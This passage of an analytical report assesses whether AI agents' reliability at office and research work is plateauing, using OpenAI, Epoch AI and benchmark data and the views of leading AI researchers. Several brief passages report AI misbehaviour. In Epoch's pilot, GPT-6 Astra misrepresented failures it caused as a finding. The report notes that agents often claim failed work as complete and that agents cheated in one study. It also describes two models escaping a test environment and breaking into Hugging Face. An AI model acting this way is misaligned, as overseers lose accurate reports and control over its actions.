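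Harnesses do least to weaken the case for a partial ceiling, one that limits reliability only on work where mistakes are hard to detect. The largest gains from harnesses so far have come on tests with clear requirements and a visible result.

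## How reliably agents do actual office and research work

Unlike benchmark tasks, everyday assignments often come without clear instructions, a prepared workspace or a grader. In 2026 a few organisations published results for agents on work that their own staff would otherwise have done. The success rates are far lower than METR's time horizons would suggest, although the best-documented ones are rising quickly.

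### Tasks that OpenAI's researchers handed over

The most detailed records come from OpenAI, in two reports with the same main title. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from 6 September, explains how the company measures success. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled *The jagged frontier*, followed on 18 November with newer measurements. Both concern tasks that researchers gave to coding agents in the course of their work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share that agents finished without human intervention:

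| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

An employer could not leave agents to do office and research work unchecked, since they still failed or needed help on more than half of it. But their success rate doubled in seven months, so these results do not show the plateau that the hypothesis describes.

METR's logistic formula gives a rough estimate of the time horizon these figures imply. In October the odds of success (successes divided by failures) were 0.85 for the shorter tasks and 0.54 for the longer ones. If typical lengths for the two bands are 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the longer tasks took about twice as long, so doubling the length divided the odds by 1.58. That gives a slope β of log₂ 1.58, or 0.66. The same calculation for March gives a slope of 1.0.

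| Implied by the two bands | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

By this estimate, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, somewhat slower than in METR's November update but still fast. The 80% horizon barely moved, as we would expect if reliability had a ceiling. But the 80% result is very fragile because it extrapolates the curve to tasks much shorter than any in the two bands. If agents had finished 15% of the longer tasks in March instead of 13%, the 80% horizon would have been 6 minutes in March and nearly tripled by October.

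Results also depended heavily on the kind of work. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI estimated 79% success for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. Serving code is fairly easy to test automatically, so ease of testing alone doesn't predict where agents do well. Even 79% is low for a job that has to go right every night. If each night is independent, the agent would get through five nights without a failure only 31% of the time.

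Agents can be very useful at these success rates if someone reviews their work. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human labour. One team had stopped holding its sessions for helping researchers fix their experiments. High-level planning still made up very little of what the agents wrote, and people decided which ideas to pursue.

### How much the 46% can be trusted

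For its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to look for evidence of how each task had turned out, and left tasks with uncertain outcomes out of the published rates. If the November figures also leave out such tasks, the effect on the reported success rate could be large. Suppose that of 100 tasks, 30 clearly succeeded, 35 clearly failed and 35 were unclear. The reported success rate would be 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 65%. Agents often report failed work as complete, so some of the unclear cases may well be failures nobody has noticed.

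The task lengths are estimates too. Nobody timed a researcher doing the same job, as METR does for some of its tasks.

A larger problem is that researchers choose what to delegate, and their choices changed during the year. The September report describes notable growth in monitoring and technical help, as well as growth in coding, which had dominated in January. A change in the mix of tasks could raise the success rate even if the agents didn't improve. If every task in March had been serving code, with 25% success, and by October 39% were monitoring, with 79% success, and the rest were still serving code, the average would have risen from 25% to 46%. The actual shift was surely less extreme. Researchers also learn which jobs an agent can handle and how to describe them, which raises the rate too.

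Other changes would have lowered it, because OpenAI also reports that researchers increasingly delegated longer and higher-level tasks. Sorting tasks by length removes part of this effect, but a three-hour task in October may have needed more judgment than a three-hour task in March. The net bias could be in either direction. Giving the March tasks to the October agents would show which, at least for tasks whose starting files still exist.

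"Without intervention" is also a stricter standard than success. From January to July, a person intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Some interventions may have rescued a failing agent, while in others a researcher may have changed the request. The stricter standard is the right one for the plateau hypothesis, which concerns work without supervision. It also matters for interpreting OpenAI's announcement that it had built an "automated research intern", which the company defined as a system that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

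The improvement may also have been expensive. In mid-August the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. By November the heaviest users had reached $23,000 a day (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). A firm that wants its invoices matched can't afford to spend that much, though OpenAI can for AI research. These totals don't include the cost per completed task, so we can't tell from them whether each gain is getting more expensive.

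### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

The research group Epoch AI graded agents against the standard it applies to its employees (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It gave six leading models 11 tasks from its regular work, covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. Models had one attempt at each task and no human help.

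*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) graded AI agents' work against the rubric items Epoch would use to judge a person's. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the items on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task. Epoch would have rejected every submission or sent it back for revision if an employee had produced it.

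The models may also have scored mainly on the easier items. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into runnable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about those models' abilities. This is more worrying than a crash because a manager who read only the conclusion would have been misled.

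Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style but still produced a chart with too much information to be readable. The models generally did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that involved judgment or learning patterns from examples.

In November, Epoch tested newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard, not even the two in the title, which led Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

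Repeated failures can look like a plateau even when the models are improving. An agent that goes from meeting 65% of a task's requirements to meeting 90% still fails the task. Epoch has also dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable one on the first try most of the time, and staff now partly automate that step. A test that drops tasks once agents can do them will always consist of tasks they can't do, so the dropped tasks are as important as the remaining scores for judging progress.

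The test gave agents one attempt at each of eleven tasks, so it can't show whether they are consistent. Epoch's staff also write for a small, expert audience, so their standard may be higher than that of many offices. Still, the test is better evidence about employment than most benchmarks with thousands of questions, because current models did actual work for people who knew what they wanted.

### Freelance projects and office benchmarks

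The lowest well-known score comes from the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of 240 projects, mostly from online freelance platforms. The projects cover areas such as game development, product design, architecture and data analysis, and professionals had already completed all of them. In late 2025 the best agent produced acceptable work on six projects (2.5%), and GPT-5 did so on four (1.7%).

According to figures quoted by a commenter on the article by Hong and colleagues, the work fell below professional standards in 45.6% of failures and was incomplete or malformed in 35.7%. The second group partly reflects problems with the files themselves, which better tools might fix sooner than better judgment would.

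That score is a year old and comes from models several generations behind the current ones, so it is weak evidence of what agents can do in December 2026. It was also too imprecise to show much about growth at the time. With only six successes, luck alone could put the result anywhere from about 1% to 5%, so an agent twice as good might not have scored noticeably higher.

In the same autumn, models of the same generation did much better on OpenAI's benchmark GDPval. Experts compared a model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which, and they rated the best model's work as good or better on nearly half of the tasks. Each GDPval task came with the necessary files and usually required one document, spreadsheet or presentation, while the freelance benchmark required a whole project that a client would accept. A model can match professionals on many single documents and still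 be unable to deliver a project, so neither number is an overall success rate for AI at office work.

Newer tests differ in the same way. *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds* (Dunham, 2026) reports that agents rarely met professional standards on another benchmark, released in mid-2026 by Scale AI, a data company that helped build the Remote Labor Index. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether an agent can operate ordinary desktop software, OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, its model from June. Astra had a fifth fewer failures and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for Sol. Ma and colleagues got only 8% on the same benchmark with Qwen 3.7-Plus, even with their improved harness. A gap that wide suggests that the scoring rules may differ as well as the models.

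Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticise GDPval for choosing areas of work by their share of the economy. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks from areas where they expect the strongest models to be most valuable, such as chip design, law, finance and quantitative trading. It deliberately leaves out government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, although it did badly at software engineering.

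GDPx omits many ordinary industries, which makes sense for tracking the leading models, its intended purpose. But many long workplace tasks are in those industries, so GDPx is less useful for testing the plateau hypothesis. If developers concentrate on the work that pays best, GDPx scores could rise for years while agents remained unreliable at running a letting agency.

Mercor's accounting benchmark does cover ordinary office work, and its best score rose between July and November, though the set of tasks also changed.

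### Whether consistency keeps up with accuracy

The finding by Rabanser and colleagues that reliability has improved much less than accuracy remains the most direct evidence for a partial ceiling. But their consistency score, (2p − 1)², also rewards agents that nearly always fail, and this can hide progress. These are the values for an agent that is gradually learning a task, compared with its chance of succeeding eight times in a row if the attempts are independent:

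| Success rate on the task | Consistency score | Eight successes in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.000001% |
| 50% | 0 | 0.4% |
| 90% | 0.64 | 43% |
| 99% | 0.96 | 92% |

An agent whose success rate on a task rises from 10% to 90% becomes much more useful, but its consistency score is the same at both rates. When agents improve from "never" to "sometimes" on a benchmark's hard tasks, their consistency falls, and when they improve from "sometimes" to "usually" on easier ones, it rises, so the two effects partly cancel. A flat consistency score is therefore weak evidence of a ceiling. An employer would learn more from pass^8, which measures how likely an agent is to succeed in all eight of eight attempts at the same task.

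Their measures of robustness and predictability don't depend on this formula, and the long sessions run by Froger and colleagues also suggest that more capable models aren't automatically more consistent. But two years of slow improvement, in models older than those in the OpenAI and Epoch results, are weak evidence that improvement will stay slow.

OpenAI's overall rate also averages work agents usually finish with work they usually don't, so a company that gave its agents only the monitoring could see a much higher rate.

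### Why benchmark horizons look so much longer

Agents finish fewer than half of OpenAI's three-hour tasks, which seems strange if they can finish a week-long software task half the time. Naam quantified this gap in November 2026, using OpenAI's data and figures on internal work from Google's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon, a model Google released publicly in October.

Naam took each company's model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, and converted it into the METR time horizon it implies. At 80% success, the implied horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. The original version of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, gave horizons 111 times OpenAI's internal one and 114 times Google's. Because the scenario's forecast depends on the date and not on the company, these nearly equal ratios mean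 that the two companies' internal horizons must be similar if they were measured at about the same time.

A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months. Agents at OpenAI were therefore doing actual research about as well as the benchmarks would have implied 18 months earlier. For Google the lag was 19 months. A lag like this would be a problem for anyone planning to cut staff next year, but it would not mean that progress had plateaued.

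Naam answers three objections to the comparison. One is that it shouldn't start from the index, which combines many benchmarks. Translating an index score into hours is also uncertain, particularly since METR had few tasks long enough to measure the newest models. The objection has some merit, but a comparison without the index gives a similar result. METR's update put the 50% horizon of models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a work week, 18 times the roughly 2.2 hours that OpenAI's two bands imply. The choice of curve can change an 80% horizon by a factor of about three, which could shrink Naam's ratio considerably but not eliminate it.

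Another objection, that Anthropic may be ahead, is weak. Such a lead would make benchmark trends driven by its models overstate what OpenAI and Google have, but Naam matched each estimate to the company's own model, and the public models have similar scores. In October, Mantell and Stewart reported index scores of 169 for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and 166 for Gemini 4 Argon. Anthropic's lead would have to be about a year and a half to explain the whole gap.

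The strongest objection is that some delegated tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to make an idea work that can't work, or to find the cause of a fault when the necessary records no longer exist. METR removes or repairs the broken tasks it finds, but nobody does this for a researcher's requests. Impossible tasks would keep even a perfect agent's score below 100%, and their effect is largest at high success rates. If 15% of the tasks are impossible, an agent needs 94% success on the others to reach 80% overall. With the October slope of 0.66, an agent achieves 94% on tasks one-eighth as long as those on which it achieves 80%. That alone could reduce Naam's ratio for OpenAI from 33 to about four. If 20% were impossible, no agent would have an 80% horizon.

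The true share of impossible tasks is unknown, so this doesn't refute Naam, but it does make 80% success a poor threshold for the comparison. At 50% success, correcting for the same 15% of impossible tasks would lengthen the horizon by a factor of only 1.7, and the 18-fold gap would shrink to about tenfold. It would be best to compare agents with people. If OpenAI's researchers could finish only 85% of the same requests alone and in the estimated time, 85% would be the right benchmark for an agent's score.

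Part of the remaining difference comes from how METR and OpenAI measure task time. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR timed people who were new to each task, whereas OpenAI's estimates may assume someone who already knows the company's code. If so, the same agent would have a longer time horizon on METR's scale, because newcomers take longer to do the same work.

The rest of the gap probably reflects messier work with less clearly stated goals, which fits METR's warning that its agents did worse on messy tasks. Naam is therefore right that benchmark horizons exaggerate what agents can do at work, though the precise ratio is unreliable.

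Naam also says the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. This claim matters most for the plateau hypothesis, since a growing gap could mean that progress on tidy tasks no longer carries over to actual work. Four months of data can't establish it, because the horizon is so sensitive that a small change in the share of impossible or badly described requests could hide a real improvement in the agents.

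Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, looked back at forecasts over 18 months and found that professional forecasters, AI researchers and Todd himself had mostly expected slower progress than what followed, while company leaders had been a little too optimistic. This seems to contradict Naam, but they can both be right, because Naam objects specifically to using benchmark horizons to infer how long a job an agent can do in a company, and because *AI 2027* was among the most aggressive forecasts available.

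### How long the last few percent might take

In the widest study of ordinary work, from April 2026, Mertens, Thompson and colleagues at MIT took more than 3,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's list of what people do in their jobs, and had workers from those occupations rate the models' output. Models completed about 50% of three-to-four-hour tasks to a minimally sufficient standard in the second quarter of 2024, and about 65% in the third quarter of 2025. They project that if such trends continue, models will succeed at most text tasks 80% to 95% of the time by 2029. Near-perfect success, or similar success at a higher standard, would take several more years.

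These rates are much higher than OpenAI's for tasks of about the same length, at least partly because the standard for success was lower. A minimally sufficient memo written from a self-contained prompt is easier to produce than a change to a company's code that works without anyone stepping in.

The delay before near-perfect success follows from the shape of the curve. Between those two dates the odds of success rose from 1 to 1.86, which is growth of about 64% a year. If the odds keep growing at that rate, the success rate looks like this:

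| Success rate | Errors per 100 tasks | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 35 | third quarter of 2025 |
| 93% | 7 | third quarter of 2029 |
| 99% | 1 | 2033 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 2038 |

The odds of success grow at the same rate throughout the table, and near the end each tenfold cut in errors takes a little under five years. On a chart of success rates, the curve would flatten after 2029 and look like a plateau, even though the number of mistakes that somebody has to find and fix would still be falling by about 40% a year.

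The projected dates depend almost entirely on the growth rate. On OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks, the odds of success nearly tripled in seven months, or about sixfold a year. At that rate, agents' success rate would rise from 46% to 99% by the middle of 2029, four years earlier than on the MIT trend. Some of that growth may come from changes in what researchers delegate. And if even a few percent of the requests are impossible, no agent will succeed on 99% of them.

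## What lab leaders and prominent researchers have said

Success rates can rise for years without showing whether today's methods will ever produce dependable agents, so many people look to the researchers who developed those methods. These researchers disagree less than headlines suggest, and most were talking about human-level intelligence rather than office work.

### Three claims that press reports merge

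According to the article *Leading AI Researchers Challenge LLM Scaling Paradigm, Revise AGI Timelines*, Ilya Sutskever, Andrej Karpathy, Richard Sutton and Yann LeCun all acknowledge that scaling has reached a plateau. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across the board.) What they actually said amounts to three different claims:

1. Training the same kind of model with more data and computing power brings progress too slowly.
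2. Today's systems are a good foundation but lack at least one essential part, such as the ability to learn on the job.
3. Language models are a dead end, so researchers should start from something else.

If the second claim is right, someone could find the missing part next year and make existing agents dependable, whereas the third implies that no addition will be enough. Sutskever said that an AI that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away, but the article misreports this as him pushing his forecast back by that much.

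| Speaker | Closest claim | Proposed way forward |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Dead end, for human-level intelligence | World models that predict the results of actions |
| Richard Sutton | Dead end, as a starting point | Agents that learn continually from their own experience |
| Ilya Sutskever | Scaling is too slow, and something is missing | A learning method that generalises as well as people do |
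| Andrej Karpathy | Several parts are missing | Ten years of work on top of language models |
| Demis Hassabis | A few parts are missing | A small number of further breakthroughs |
| Dario Amodei | None of the three | The present path |
| Sam Altman | None of the three | The present path |

### Yann LeCun and world models

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on neural networks. At Davos in January 2025, while still Meta's chief AI scientist, he predicted that a new kind of AI would emerge "within the next three to five years" (World Economic Forum transcript). He also said that by then no sensible person would still build an AI system around today's kind of language model (AIwire, *Meta's Chief AI Scientist Yann LeCun Questions the Longevity of Current GenAI*, 2025). If he is right, the leading AI systems should have something other than a language model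 at their core by January 2030.

A year later LeCun had left Meta to start his own company, AMI Labs. "We're never going to get to human-level intelligence by training LLMs," he said at Davos, according to Fortune (2026). He also said there that agents built on language models were "a recipe for disaster", according to Stellar Moments's *Yann LeCun* (2026), continuing the criticism he began in 2023 with his argument about compounding errors.

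A world model predicts what will happen next, including the results of a particular action. LeCun's version, called JEPA (joint embedding predictive architecture), learns from video by turning it into an abstract description and predicting how that description will change. In a film of a car approaching a junction, it would try to predict which way the car turns, but not the reflections in its windows. A commenter on the forum post by rbanffy (2026), *Yann LeCun's new venture is a contrarian bet against large language models*, quotes LeCun as saying that a model that tries to predict every detail of the future will fail. An agent with a good world model could compare the likely results of several actions before choosing one, which would be useful when an action is hard to undo, such as paying a supplier.

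The evidence for this approach is still thin. *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that preprints from researchers around LeCun in late May gave a theoretical justification for JEPA's training target, but also showed that current models remain brittle. *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (Cadot, 2026) reports that LeCun and Randall Balestriero published a study on 29 October in which, they say, a small model formed a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. That would be a good reason to doubt that size matters most. But a model with a better picture of the world isn't necessarily a better agent, and bookkeeping, for example, mainly requires a good picture of one company's accounts.

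LeCun's position stayed the same during 2026. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he told a conference in Paris in July that language models are useful and handle sequences of symbols well, but won't lead to real intelligence. In Seoul on 12 October, he pointed out that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours, while no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *“AI教父”杨立昆* (2026), also reports that he considers language models excellent at programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences. This concession is relevant to workplace tasks because ledgers and contracts are more like program code than traffic.

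### Ilya Sutskever and the return to research

Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist before he co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI). In *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel published on 25 November 2025, he said that what AI companies are doing "will go some distance and then peter out". He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Computers were already so large that he didn't believe another hundredfold increase in their size would transform everything, so he thought the field had to look for new ideas again.

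Although Sutskever used the phrase "peter out", he added that current systems would continue to improve. When Patel asked what stalling would look like, he said that the leading companies might all end up in a similar position, possibly with "stupendous revenue". The Decoder (2025) reports that he later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements and progress would not stall, but that "something important" would still be missing. He ruled out scaling as a way to reach a system that learns like a person, but left open whether the improved models could do a company's accounts.

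Sutskever suspects that developers design training exercises with benchmarks in mind, and that the resulting skills don't carry over well to other work. This would explain why a model can do brilliantly on a test but, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one, then bring back the first while fixing the second. He compared today's models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, and said that a student who does very well after only 100 hours will probably have the better career.

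A year later, Naam found a gap between benchmark horizons and companies' records. Poor generalisation could explain it, but so could other causes, such as vague or impossible requests, so the finding doesn't confirm this diagnosis.

Sutskever wants to discover why people generalise so much better than models do. People learn mathematics and programming quickly, and evolution can't have prepared them for such recent skills. He infers that people have a better general method of learning, which a machine could also use, although he allows that neurons may simply do more computation than researchers think. He declined to describe his ideas about the method.

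Sutskever did discuss one ingredient, a *value function*, which estimates during a task how well things are going. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. An agent trained with a value function could likewise learn from a bad decision on the first day of a long job, instead of waiting for a single score at the end. But he thinks a value function would only make training more efficient, and that developers could get the same result more slowly without one.

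A research programme is hard to assess when its central idea is secret. The interview also predates most of the models in this year's tests, so it can't be treated as a judgment of them.

### Richard Sutton and learning from experience

Richard Sutton helped to invent reinforcement learning and won the 2024 Turing Award for it. In September 2025, Patel summed up Sutton's view of language models in *Richard Sutton* as a "dead end". Sutton himself said that developers who begin with language models are "starting in the wrong place". He argued that a language model learns what a person would say, whereas an intelligent agent has to learn what will happen when it acts. He added that an agent also needs a goal, because without one it has no way to judge whether it did well.

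Patel objected that reinforcement learning already gives models goals, such as finding a correct proof. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case because the model can calculate the consequences of each step, while it has to learn the consequences of actions in the world from experience. Office work includes both kinds of task. Software can calculate how a ledger entry will change the balances, but not how a supplier will respond to a demand for a discount.

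Sutton also claimed that language models change nothing in response to an unexpected event. Agents learned to cheat in the failed pilot that Froger and colleagues ran, so this claim is too strong, at least for behavior within a session. His objection is stronger when applied to what happens after a reset.

On 14 July 2026 Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed left Keen, the game developer John Carmack's AI company, to found Oak Lab (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). They want to build an agent that learns in real time on 20 watts of power (Nichols, 2026, *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*). Their design is called OaK, for "options and knowledge". An option is an action that extends over time, such as flying to another city. The agent learns what each option leads to and uses this to plan. David Silver, another of Sutton's former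 students and the creator of the Go program AlphaGo, has announced a company with a similar approach (钟, 2026, *年近70，强化学习之父Sutton创业成立Oak Lab，向LLM范式宣战*).

The obstacle they have to overcome is *catastrophic forgetting*. If a network changes all its weights to fit one new example, it damages what it already knew. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast, Sutton described two remedies:

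- Each weight gets its own step size, which sets how far it moves in response to a new example. The network learns these step sizes too, and most become tiny, so new lessons change only a few weights.
- The network keeps adding new units with random weights. Ordinary training has this random variety only at the start and gradually uses it up. Training then tests which of the new units are useful. Sutton and colleagues published this method, *continual backprop*, in *Nature*.

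Javed thinks the same methods would work for language models if developers trained a new model with them from the start. If so, Oak Lab's work might supply a missing part for language models rather than replace them. The result would still count as a new architecture under this report's definition.

Sutton spoke more warmly about language models on the podcast than he had in 2025. He called them "an amazing scientific breakthrough" and estimated that fluent language was "like 20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". But he still believed that systems limited to human knowledge would eventually lose to systems that learn for themselves, and he thought language models might be "at risk" when that happens.

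### Andrej Karpathy, Demis Hassabis and the missing parts

Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI who later worked at Tesla, spoke most directly about workplace tasks. In *Andrej Karpathy*, an interview published on 17 October 2025, he told Patel that people should judge an agent like an employee or an intern. He said nobody gives agents an employee's work yet because "they just don't work". They weren't intelligent enough, he said, couldn't use a computer well enough, and forgot what people told them. He called this "the decade of agents" in response to people in the industry who had called this the year of agents.

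Karpathy forecast slow progress, not a plateau. He used agents every day and called the remaining problems tractable. He gave no detailed calculation for his ten-year estimate, but cited about 15 years of watching predictions succeed or fail and said "it just feels like a decade to me".

Andrej Karpathy described why reliability takes so long in a passage that the commenter Imnimo quotes in a forum thread titled *Andrej Karpathy*. A "nine" is a tenfold cut in failures, so 90% success is one nine and 99% is two. Karpathy said that "every single nine is the same amount of work" and that his team at Tesla got through two or three in about five years. That is one every 20 to 30 months. At that pace, going from 90% to 99.999% would take seven to ten years. Going from 90% to 99%, which may be enough for many office tasks, would take at most two and a half years.

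Measurements from 2026 suggest one pace slower than Tesla's and one faster. If the MIT trend for text tasks continues, each further nine of reliability would take a little under five years. On OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks, each would take about 15 months, if the recent growth continues and doesn't come mainly from changes in what researchers delegate.

Karpathy also gave the best reply to Sutton. He argued that animals don't learn everything from experience, since a zebra can run within minutes of being born, an ability built in by evolution. He sees pretraining on text as a crude but practical substitute for evolution. At OpenAI, he had tried skipping pretraining in a project where agents learned to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. They succeeded so rarely by chance that they had almost nothing to learn from. Developers now train such agents on top of a language model,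 so their first attempts are roughly sensible. This doesn't prove that Sutton's approach will fail, but it shows that starting from scratch has a serious drawback.

Karpathy proposes keeping the language model and improving it. He would like to remove much of its memorised knowledge and keep what he calls the cognitive core, the part that can reason and solve problems. He suspects that models rely too heavily on their training text, which would make them worse at handling situations the internet doesn't cover.

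Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expects that a few more breakthroughs will be needed in addition to scaling. At Davos in January 2026 he put human-level AI "five to 10 years" away, according to Fortune. Google researchers are working on one possible missing part, lasting memory, with designs such as Titans and Hope. In Hassabis's view, language models could be part of the final system, while LeCun and Sutton give them a minor role or none.

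### Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and the present path

Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the boldest forecasts at the same meeting in Davos. According to the summary in Slashdot's *AI Luminaries Clash At Davos Over How Close Human-Level Intelligence Really Is*, he predicted that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year, reach "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two, and eliminate half of white-collar jobs within five. These forecasts contradict the plateau hypothesis, because half of white-collar jobs could hardly disappear by January 2031 unless agents were doing long tasks with little supervision.

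Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on the Relentless podcast on 25 July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney disputed this in *We are not 'in the singularity' with AI* (Mapping Ignorance, 2026). They use Vernor Vinge's 1993 definition, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and improves itself so quickly that people can no longer predict or control it. They argue that current models can't improve themselves because their weights don't change after training.

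A model with fixed weights could still help to build its successor, as OpenAI's agents already do under the direction of its researchers, so fixed weights don't fully settle the question. But a literal reading of Altman's remark doesn't fit OpenAI's own plans, which in September were to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI still needs people to direct its research, so it is not yet in Vinge's singularity. Altman's remark also contains no date or measure, so no result could prove it wrong.

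The March 2028 target is mainly evidence of what OpenAI expects. If success rates on its delegated tasks keep growing as they did from March to October 2026, agents will finish about 92% of both two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour tasks by then. That would be remarkable, but a researcher also has to choose projects that take months and recognise when one isn't working. The target therefore depends on fast progress on judgment tasks, where the evidence is weakest.

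Both sides have drawn on the same incident. Days before Altman's remark, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment during a security evaluation and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Riemer and Peter note that the model was unchanged afterwards and had learned nothing. LeCun blamed the people who set up the test, saying the environments "were leaky and horribly designed", as Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. Neither point makes the models less capable, since they carried out a difficult series of actions with fixed weights and without human help. But one such success is little evidence of how reliably they could do ordinary work.

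### How much weight the testimony deserves

Nearly everyone quoted here gains if others believe them. Smith (2025) reported that LeCun was seeking a valuation of about $3.5 billion for his company before it had launched, and Tech Times reports that it has since raised $1.03 billion. Sutskever's company, SSI, had raised $3 billion by the time of his interview. Sutton gave his 2026 interview to a venture capital firm and mentioned that he had talked with his hosts that day about investing. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis run companies that sell language models and spend enormous sums to train them. The rivalry is also personal. LeCun told Forlini that Amodei was "completely deluded".

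However, LeCun and Sutton held their opinions before they had a commercial motive for them. LeCun called language models doomed in 2023, when he worked for a company building them. Sutton has argued since at least 2019 that methods based on human knowledge eventually lose. Their beliefs probably led them to their companies, although a founder who has raised a billion dollars from investors may now find it harder to change his mind.

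Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. Hassabis says that language models aren't enough, even though he sells them. LeCun, who sells an alternative, says that they excel at code and mathematics. In measurements, language models do well on checkable work and less well elsewhere, which fits both statements well.

Most of these statements are about intelligence in general, not whether a chatbot can reliably do long workplace tasks on its own. LeCun's standard is a child's grasp of the physical world, and Sutton has said that understanding a squirrel would take researchers most of the way to human intelligence. An agent could fail both standards and still close a company's books. Sutskever wants a system that can learn any job, but an employer may need it to do only one. Only Karpathy and Amodei spoke directly about replacing employees, and their estimates differ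 by several years.

### Which predictions have come due

| Prediction | Date made | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei: AI replaces the work of all software developers | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Amodei: "Nobel-level" research in several fields | January 2026 | January 2028 |
| OpenAI: an automated AI researcher | By September 2026 | March 2028 |
| LeCun: a new kind of AI takes over from language models | January 2025 | 2028 to 2030 |
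| Amodei: half of white-collar jobs disappear | January 2026 | January 2031 |
| Hassabis: human-level AI | January 2026 | 2031 to 2036 |
| Karpathy: agents that work like employees | October 2025 | About 2035 |
| Sutskever: AI that learns as well as a person | November 2025 | 2030 to 2045 |

Most of these dates are still years away. The "year of agents" that Karpathy objected to has passed, and the Remote Labor Index results from late 2025 show that it failed by his standard. OpenAI says it has met its earlier goal of an automated research intern, though it chose the definition itself.

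Amodei's first deadline is less than two months away, and his prediction will almost certainly fail if he meant it literally. Even the best agent failed most of its attempts at whole programming projects in tests by Zeng and colleagues. However, Slashdot paraphrases the forecast instead of quoting it. AI could also write nearly all of a company's code long before it replaced the people who decide what to build and check that it works.

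The period covered by LeCun's prediction begins in just over a year. Nearly two years after he made it, the leading agents in all the tests described here still have a language model at their core. This doesn't refute him yet, because a new design could spread quickly once it worked. If the leading agents are still built this way in January 2030, his claim that nobody sensible would still use language models like this will have been wrong, whether or not the models ever reach human-level intelligence.

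## What evidence would confirm or refute a plateau

Most of the lab leaders' predictions can't be checked for years, and some don't include a measure. A useful test of the plateau hypothesis has to specify what to measure, what result would confirm or refute it, and by when, and both sides have to agree on these terms before the results arrive.

### A test for each version

The thresholds below are judgment calls. Someone who rejects one should be able to propose another.

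| Version | What to measure | Would support it | Would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard ceiling | Tasks that employees finish but no agent ever has, with 100 attempts at each | Not one success after two years of new models | Repeated success on most of them |
| Diminishing returns | The 80% horizon on unseen office tasks | It grows by less than half in a year while the computing power used for training triples | It at least doubles every year, and each doubling costs no more than the last |
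| Partial ceiling on reliability | pass@8 and pass^8 on the same office jobs | In two years pass@8 rises by 20 points and pass^8 by less than 5 | pass^8 rises above 90% |
| Partial ceiling on ill-defined work | How often experts accept a piece of work without knowing who did it | No rise in two years, while scores on checkable work keep rising | Experts accept agents' work as often as employees' |

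All four versions would be refuted for a particular kind of work if agents did month-long jobs of that kind for a year, with fixed weights and nobody checking their work, and left serious errors no more often than employees do.

A flat horizon is evidence of a plateau only if developers kept trying to raise it. If they paused training for safety reasons, agents would also stop improving, but that wouldn't be evidence that the architecture had reached its limit.

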